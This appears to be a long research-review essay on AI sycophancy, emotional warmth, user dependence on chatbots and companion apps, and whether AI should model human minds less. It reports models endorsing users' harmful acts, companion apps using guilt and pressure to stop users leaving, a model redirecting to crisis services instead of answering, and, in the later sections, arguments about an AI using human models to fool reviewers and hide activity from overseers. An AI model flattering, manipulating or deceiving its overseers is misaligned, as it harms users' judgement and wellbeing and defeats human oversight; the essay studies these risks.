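The Oxford models became friendlier and also agreed more with false beliefs. An experiment has to vary tone and agreement separately to show which one affects the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately in one of three experiments on how flattering advice affects people in a quarrel.

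The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%. The models' rate would then be about 88%, compared with about 58% if the increase were relative. The rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the user, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

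Cheng and colleagues took a second set of prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

The three experiments involved 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects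 were larger in the imagined quarrels, at up to 62% and 28% respectively. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice.

The first experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to reconcile. The harm came from the chatbot's agreement, so making it less warm but just as agreeable would not protect users.

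Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. That gives developers the same bad incentive as thumbs-up ratings do.

### Compared with no advice at all

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. They left out a neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also didn't include a group that received no advice, so their results can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

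Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected those decisions to move further apart.

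This is likely because even slanted advice contained useful facts and some counterarguments. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't leave them further apart than no advice did. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

These results can be reconciled with Cheng's. Cheng and colleagues compared reactions to approval and disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared reactions to some flattery and a lot of it. People may like a moderate amount best. The studies also involved different decisions. An investor can accept a correction without feeling like a bad person, but someone who has hurt a friend may find that harder. A tenant is more like the investor when deciding whether to pay for a lawyer, and more like Cheng's participants after shouting at the landlord.

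### How current models do

The Oxford models are all old now, and newer models show almost none of the problem on simple tests. In a small trial in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four newer models almost never gave in to plain false claims or pushback, and sycophancy was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and test. Anthropic's own audits also show gradual improvement. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

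Newer models are also less likely to offer comfort in place of help. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) used a test in which raters imagine deleting every supportive sentence from a reply and check whether a useful answer remains. In one example, a user has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that only says to take time and lean on friends would fail. On 130 problems that contained an unwelcome fact, such as a missed eligibility deadline, GPT-4o failed 17% of the time and its successor GPT-5.4 never failed. Some models make the opposite mistake and offer solutions to people who only want to be heard. The leading models did this in about 8% of such cases, and one small model did it in 42%.

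Long conversations are much harder. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026 against a simulated user who keeps pressing over five messages. In one illustrative example, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A model can fail by agreeing without evidence that it was deliberate, or by correcting the draft and ignoring the frustration. The researchers scored these failures separately.

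With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to test for it, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. The rates overstate how common sycophancy is in everyday use, because the researchers favored scenarios that another model had already failed. But models that pass simple tests are still sometimes sycophantic.

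### Getting both

Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini. But the models more often ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings. In conversations designed to test this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

In a third set of instructions, the researchers told four models to be firm about facts, proportionately warm, and attentive to what the user had disclosed. Sycophancy fell by about half or more, to 8% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for Gemini, while failures to acknowledge feelings stayed at two or fewer out of 110 conversations. The accuracy-only instructions still produced less sycophancy, so some trade-off remained, but most of the coldness was avoidable. The researchers wrote the third set with their own scoring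 rules in mind, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

Training for both qualities has had more mixed results. When Shi and colleagues fitted the tone to the subject, the rate at which their Llama model resisted sycophancy rose, but only from 3.7% to 9.6%. They also rewarded one small model mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts, as one might expect, since the reward largely left out both honesty and recall. They leave a reward for both empathy and correctness to future work.

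Ariel and Laban found more encouraging results in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. On problems that combined distress with an unwelcome fact, the version trained to imitate example replies offered comfort in place of help 52% of the time. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, this fell to 14%. The Oxford researchers used only imitation, so a company that adds warmth and then trains on careful comparisons might undo some of the harm. The result would depend heavily on who makes the comparisons, since users who like flattery would push the model toward it.

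Together, these studies make it unlikely that warmth necessarily conflicts with truth. But adding warmth everywhere without protecting accuracy is risky, and the small companies that build companion apps may well do this.

### What these experiments left alone

None of these researchers made a model better or worse at inferring feelings. The Oxford training changed what the models expressed, which made them agree more. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone directly, and Pulipaka and colleagues varied the instructions. Even the steering experiment in which a "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic changed the model's own state, not its reading of the user.

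The warm models lost more accuracy than the original models when given the same sad sentences, most likely because they had learned a worse way of responding to sadness. Nobody measured whether the two versions recognised sadness equally well, though. This finding still comes closest to a case against having models infer users' emotions, since a model that responds differently to a sad user must have detected the sadness in some way.

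Emotional cues can also mislead a model that hasn't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. After training on examples that resembled the tests, its accuracy fell by only about 4 points. But the same emotional sentences made every model the researchers tested more honest under pressure.

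This evidence supports limits on what a system expresses and how readily it agrees, but gives little reason to limit what it infers. If the tenant writes that they can't face moving and that the notice must be invalid, the system can briefly acknowledge that this is hard, then say that the notice looks valid and when the reply is due. A system that couldn't tell the tenant was frightened might get the law right and still fail as Gemini did under the accuracy-only instructions, by ignoring the person's fear.

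## Does an emotionally responsive AI make people dependent on it?

An emotionally responsive AI does make people dependent on it to a degree. People who spent four weeks talking to a chatbot designed to build a relationship with them became more attached to it than people who talked to one designed to be distant, and they ended the month no happier and no less lonely. The differences were modest, and researchers disagree about whether such attachment amounts to dependence.

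A tenant who gets a kind and accurate reply about an eviction notice may come back the next evening, and there is nothing wrong with that. To find out whether this habit becomes emotional dependence, which harms people or does them no good, researchers have to follow people for weeks and measure how much they want to use the chatbot, how much they enjoy using it, and how the rest of their life is going.

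### Turning one trait up and down

The best evidence of this kind comes from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, displays emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about "itself" over time and shows that it is invested in the user.

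Telling a model in words to behave like this is unreliable, because users can talk it out of the role. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that were following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. So the researchers used a steering vector instead. They assembled 15,896 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. A training procedure then searched for a vector $v$ that made the first kind of reply more probable when added and the second kind more probable when subtracted. At one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the model's activations $h$ became

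$$h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. The trials used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves as Meta released it. Under the same requests to change style, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In a separate test, 297 people found that the chatbot became steadily more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose but stayed about equally coherent. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, but its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking in the trials may therefore come from flattery. The vector changed what the model expressed, and the researchers did not vary how well it inferred people's feelings.

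### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the strength, the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between daily use and a single session are weaker evidence.

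The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two distant ones, averaged over the month of daily use. All figures except those in the last row are points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
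| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Wanting to consult it between sessions, and acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference |

These averages don't show how responses changed over time. In the first session, the friendlier chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth session as people tired of the friendlier versions and warmed to the distant ones. Sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose in every group, and faster with the friendlier chatbots. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good.

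The feeling of being understood, by contrast, declined every week in every group. It was higher with the friendlier chatbots, but it also declined faster with them.

Nearly all these effects were measured by comparing a friendly chatbot with one the researchers had made colder than normal. The difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller.

Because people may exaggerate their feelings on a questionnaire, the researchers also gave participants the option of spending some time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. In the daily trial, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some of this is politeness, since people also say please to machines. But the chatbot's friendliness affected whether people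 said goodbye only among those who had talked to it for a month.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction can keep wanting something they no longer like, as when a gambler goes on betting long after it has stopped being fun. Milder versions are common, such as picking up a phone for no reason and feeling slightly worse afterward.

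Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this with the friendlier chatbots. Over the month, participants enjoyed the chatbots less but felt more distress at being separated from them, and by the end they were more inclined to seek AI companionship. The drop in enjoyment alone would not be worrying, since excitement also fades in marriages and friendships. But participants also felt less and less understood, whereas good friends come to understand each other better over time.

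The researchers also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 45.2% both rose, and for 18.1% both fell. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. This does not mean that 23% of participants became dependent. Individual trends over four weeks are noisy, so some people would land in that group by chance, and many people in it had been talking to one of the distant chatbots.

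The differences between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. For every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics had the same effect. Combining the two, as companion apps typically do, led to one more case for every 11 people.

### Nobody got healthier

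The researchers measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and found that the friendlier chatbots made no detectable difference. Had people who grew attached also become less lonely or anxious, their attachment might have been worthwhile. The friendlier chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation (2.5 points), but this effect shrank over the month.

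People who discussed their personal lives ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations probably didn't do damage, because compared with people who had only one session, those who had them stayed the same and those who debated policy improved a little. Kirk and colleagues suggest an opportunity cost, meaning that people could have spent the time on something more useful. The model had no therapeutic training, so the result doesn't contradict the trials in which therapy chatbots relieved depression.

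Memory had little effect. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory didn't affect their health or how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points, compared with 14.5 for relationship-seeking). Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with friendlier versions were more likely to think it remembered them. At least over a month of short conversations, a developer worried about attachment would achieve more by changing what a chatbot expresses than by deleting its memory, though stored records of people's troubles are still a privacy risk.

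### A medium dose is not automatically a safe dose

In this trial, attachment was strongest at a relationship-seeking level of +0.5 and lower at +1, so making a chatbot moderately friendly may not be the cautious choice. People apparently found the most relationship-seeking version off-putting, perhaps because claims of lived experience sound false coming from a machine.

The moderate version was also the most engaging. A company that tested several personalities and kept the one users preferred would therefore end up, without intending to, near the strength that produces the most attachment. A company that toned down an overbearing companion might make users more attached to it.

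Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, with scores rising by nearly a point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of +0.28. If that trend has continued, ordinary assistants have been moving towards the peak.

The trial tested only five strengths, too few to locate the peak precisely, and the peak might lie elsewhere for another model or in a country with different manners. Attachment is also not the same as harm. But the result shows that reducing warmth doesn't always make people less attached. At the coldest setting, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the AI felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

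### What heavy use says about cause

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, such as compulsive checking.

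None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, and this finding made the headlines. It has at least three possible explanations. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use a chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup in the second week, may increase both loneliness and use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for a breakup during the study. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, which is not much time to take away from their social lives.

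*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and OpenAI's data on its own users. It reports that using voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for usage time. That adjustment could mislead, because the researchers did not assign usage times, and a person's mood may affect both how long they talk and how they feel at the end.

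The usage data do show how unevenly emotional use is spread. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and pet names. OpenAI compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average across all users would hide the people most at risk. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

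Loneliness and chatbot use probably each lead to the other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found an association in both directions. The evidence on companion apps, which attract people looking for a relationship, is similarly mixed. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika turned increasingly to relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. The 18 users interviewed often said they had turned to a companion after a loss or a breakup, so some of the distress came before they used the app.

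### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing at random who loses access to the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and installed software that blocked the main ones. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the final survey.

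This is a small effect. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, notes that the study was designed to detect differences of 0.30 or more. Dolan also notes that the main analysis departed from the preregistered one, though the original method gave similar estimates. About 81% of the two-week group kept fully to the break. Anyone who couldn't face two weeks without ChatGPT would not have signed up, so the trial may have missed the most dependent users.

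The trial also provides little evidence about emotional responsiveness, because participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and errands. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants wrote that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. A tenant who gets a good letter from a chatbot has one less reason to call their sister for help, even if the chatbot writes coolly. Making an assistant less warm would not prevent this displacement, but the assistant could suggest asking the sister.

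### Saying goodbye to a companion

Some companion apps press users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, tested what six apps do when someone tries to leave. A language model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 answers from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions that seem to demand an answer, and carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye.

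These tactics exploit good manners, since most people find it rude to walk away from someone who is upset or has just asked them something. They require hardly any understanding of the individual user. An app could send the same hurt-sounding reply to everyone, so limiting what it infers about users' feelings would not stop the tactics. The developer has to change what the app expresses and check whether the app is being trained to prolong conversations.

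### When the company changes the companion

When people become attached to an AI, the company that runs it also gains power over them, whether or not it wants that power. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss.

Two updates showed how users can react to such a loss. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, and some adult users took it as a rejection by their partner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from around these updates, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The share of negative posts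 rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

Reddit posters are not typical users, and the wording of a post can't be used to diagnose dependence. Some complaints about GPT-5 may also have come from people who thought it was a worse product. But the protest was large enough to change OpenAI's plans. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, the company restored GPT-4o as an option and later scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

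GPT-4o was also the model whose flattery OpenAI had to correct that April. Withdrawing a flattering model hurts some of the people attached to it, but keeping it exposes them to more flattery. It is easier to avoid creating the attachment in the first place. For people who already have it, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes planned endings, in which a companion clearly marks role-play as fiction, helps the user practise relationships with people, and teaches skills they can still use after it is gone. At the time, no platform had built anything like this.

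De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient by giving them a sense of security, and he does not regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that the company behind the AI can take that security away.

### Handing over judgement

People can also come to depend on a chatbot to make decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using automated tools so that nobody read users' messages without permission. They searched for three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the AI, and that the user would let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

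Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. The cases clustered in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users had Claude write dozens of romantic messages, with instructions on when to send each one, and appeared to send them nearly word for word. Some of them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

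Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, since researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone did next. They also count conversations rather than people. Anthropic's researchers examined each transcript separately, so they could not see someone gradually giving up their own judgement over many unremarkable chats, which is how dependence would usually develop. The rates are low, but services with hundreds of millions of users would still produce many potentially harmful conversations.

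Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than usual. Kirk and colleagues' participants also preferred the friendlier chatbots most strongly at first, but the appeal wore off. Both results add to the case against training on users' immediate reactions. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed in that time.

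### Attachment, addiction or neither

Some psychologists think this discussion uses clinical words too loosely. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

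Attachment and addiction can both be defined strictly. In attachment theory, which began with children and their parents, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when separated. Being fond of a chatbot or using it daily is not enough to make it an attachment figure. Addiction requires that people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out the rest of their life, or continue despite real harm. People can turn to a chatbot for reassurance without doing any of these.

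By that standard, Kirk and colleagues' trial doesn't establish attachment either. Its main measure was a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, which covers one of the four functions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also warns that some questionnaires used in other studies may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who feels uneasy when the chatbot goes down may be worried only about a deadline. Some definitions also combine the two ideas. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports one that describes generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems combined with difficulty in stopping.

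Some people, though, say they are addicted to chatbots. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a University of British Columbia study of 334 Reddit posts and comments on the subject. Users wrote that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried to quit and failed, which are standard signs of a behavioural addiction. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers suggest that design is partly to blame, because a chatbot can grant almost any wish instantly. Posts like these show that some people are in trouble, but they can't show how many, or what their lives were like before they used chatbots.

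The review makes a good case against the word "addiction", based on missing evidence. But its 12 studies were a small and admittedly incomplete selection, and a failure to demonstrate attachment by strict criteria doesn't show that it is absent. Developers also don't need a diagnosis before they act, because a habit that people enjoy less, want more and gain nothing from is a poor outcome for a product even if no clinician would treat it.

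### A standard for healthy influence

An assistant that completes every task well could still leave its users worse off in other ways. To address this, Kirk and colleagues proposed a standard called socioaffective alignment in an earlier 2025 paper. As Phang and colleagues explain it, an AI system should meet fixed goals for its tasks and also fit into its users' social and psychological lives, which keep changing, partly under the system's own influence. The corresponding failure is social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues such as flattery or mirroring to get higher ratings, even though this harms the person's longer-term well-being.

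In the tenant's case, an ordinary evaluation would check whether the letter was good and whether the tenant was satisfied. A socioaffective evaluation would also check, a month later, whether the tenant still called the sister, felt more able to deal with the next letter, and on reflection approved of the role the chatbot had taken on. Researchers can measure much of this. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up than people who had stopped for a day.

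The proposal identifies what ordinary evaluations miss better than it defines what counts as healthy. Two people may have the same habits with an AI companion, one for good reasons and the other to avoid their friends. Asking users doesn't fully settle whether their use is healthy, because the system can influence their answers. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who felt sadder about losing the chatbot were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and the friendlier chatbots increased both.

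Checking whether an AI is a healthy influence on its users could also become intrusive. To know whether a user is withdrawing from friends, a company would have to track that person's feelings and relationships for months and keep the results, which is more than it needs to do to help someone write a letter. Companies can answer most of the same questions by running trials with volunteers before they release a model, without keeping a permanent record of anyone else's troubles.

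## Would an AI be safer if it modelled human minds less?

A narrow scientific system would probably be safer if it modelled human minds less, provided it can do its job without learning much about people. This is less practical for a chatbot, which learns from human writing and is of little use unless it understands its users. Experiments also suggest that personal facts about someone usually make an AI only slightly more persuasive to them, although hardly any have tested knowledge of the person's feelings.

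The remedies discussed so far limit what a system expresses, what it remembers or what its training rewards. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant went further and called for more research on advanced AI that knows as little as possible about people. A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts human beliefs, feelings, approval or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. People give such answers with limited information and time, so what they approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection.

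### A transit system that looks good

Suppose developers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't certain it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on made-up cities, some outlandish. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. Should the city now use the AI to design its real transit system?

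Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the AI's designs more if it didn't model humans. An AI that knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about its reviewers can't aim for their approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what they like, its designs may be partly good and partly tailored to the review, which makes the review a less independent check.

An AI that knows how to please its reviewers could make their approval much less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and that reviewers approve any design that looks good to them. If 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good, the reviewers approve 90 of each, so half of the approved designs are good. If the AI knows how to please the reviewers, and 90% of the bad designs look good too, they approve the same 90 good designs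 along with 810 bad ones, so only 10% of the approved designs are good.

A tenth of the designs were good before anyone reviewed them, so the review has achieved nothing. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

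An approval multiplies the odds that a design is good by the approval rate for good designs divided by the rate for bad ones. When reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, the ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. When bad designs look good as often as good ones do, the ratio is 1 and the city learns nothing from an approval.

The calculation assumes that both AIs are equally good at designing transit, which favours the one without a human model. An AI that understood why passengers avoid a dark underpass might design better stations. If half of its 1,000 designs were good, half of the approved ones would be too, even if 90% of its bad designs fooled the reviewers. So the argument is strongest where knowing about people helps an AI to impress its reviewers more than it helps with the work itself.

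Understanding human minds also doesn't make an AI fool its reviewers unless something, such as training on approval, pushes it to use that understanding on them. Reviewers put some of this pressure even on an AI that knows nothing about people. Each time they spot a flaw and the developers adjust the AI, they favour versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to do less harm because it happens only between versions, whereas an AI with a human model can aim at approval throughout its search for a design. They compare an AI with a human model to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

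### When something goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers' mistakes would have the worst outcomes in a system that models what people value. Suppose a bug makes a powerful AI pursue its objective without limit but in reverse, minimising what it should maximise. The result may be terrible even if the objective concerns puzzles, but nothing directs that AI towards human suffering in particular. An AI whose objective is a detailed model of human preferences will seek out whatever people most want to avoid.

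An AI that cares about people's welfare also gives criminals a way to control it. They can threaten the people it cares about, as kidnappers threaten children to control their parents.

Manipulation is a more familiar danger. An AI with a good model of human psychology can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so it can hide its activities more easily. Kumar and Garrabrant think a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them.

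Finally, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, modelling them could also produce parts of the system that pursue goals of their own, but Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

These arguments don't all apply to a chatbot that infers that a tenant is frightened. The reversed objective and the threats matter for an AI whose goal is human welfare, and the concern about mind crime depends on unsettled questions about consciousness. The argument about manipulation applies to present systems, but knowledge of human minds also has good uses. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls research on models of human thinking "dual use". Such models could help engineers design safe ways for a machine to hand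 control back to a person, but could also help an AI deceive people on a large scale.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, proposed letting an AI model minds only through an approved class of models. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes this limit for a "genie", Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. The hope is that an AI that understands materials and technology very well but minds poorly could still achieve something of great importance, and would be easier for developers to make safe.

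| Subject | What the genie may model | What it may not model |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and machines | Anything, in full detail | No restriction |
| People in general | Whatever the approved models cover | Anything more detailed |
| Its programmers | Perhaps some of their intentions | Enough of their psychology to manipulate them |
| Distant civilisations and superintelligent AIs | Nothing | Their thinking |
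| Itself | Some of its own workings | Whatever would make it easy to improve itself |

Arbital doesn't specify which models of people to approve, but requires them to be clearly too simple to be conscious. For a transit system, an approved model might be the rule that most passengers take the faster of two routes. The genie could use it to predict crowding, but could not simulate how the head of the planning committee would react to a map.

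This is the clearest proposal for partial understanding, because it limits what a system infers as well as what it does afterwards. But it would make the genie a poor helper for the tenant. An approved rule might state that people with eviction notices are often frightened and need short letters, and the genie would then write a short letter for every tenant. It couldn't work out that this tenant was overwhelmed and that the next one wanted every detail. It also couldn't recognise that a request for help with a story was about the user's own death.

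The limit is also hard to enforce. The genie would need to detect reliably when it was starting to model a person, including when it was modelling something people affect, such as traffic or house prices. One design detects these cases automatically and sends them to the approved models. Another uses only algorithms its developers fully understand, and people approve each new subject the genie may model. This second design would take constant vigilance, and people could hardly keep up if the genie proposed a new subject every second.

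Both designs require developers to know what the AI is modelling. That is hard with a large language model because it uses the same emotion representations for its users and for characters in novels.

A comment below the Arbital page raises two other doubts. The commenter would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and this doubt is hard to answer for any product that has to compete with chatbots. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that stays under control until it starts thinking about people, since a fault like that would probably cause trouble elsewhere too. This second doubt is less damaging, because a precaution can be worth having when a system may contain faults that nobody has found.

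### Can people oversee an AI that knows nothing about them?

In 2021 Garrabrant debated whether AI systems should avoid modelling humans with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. With enough work, overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. Garrabrant had little hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Overseers could at least check whether an AI was following a ban on all thinking about people.

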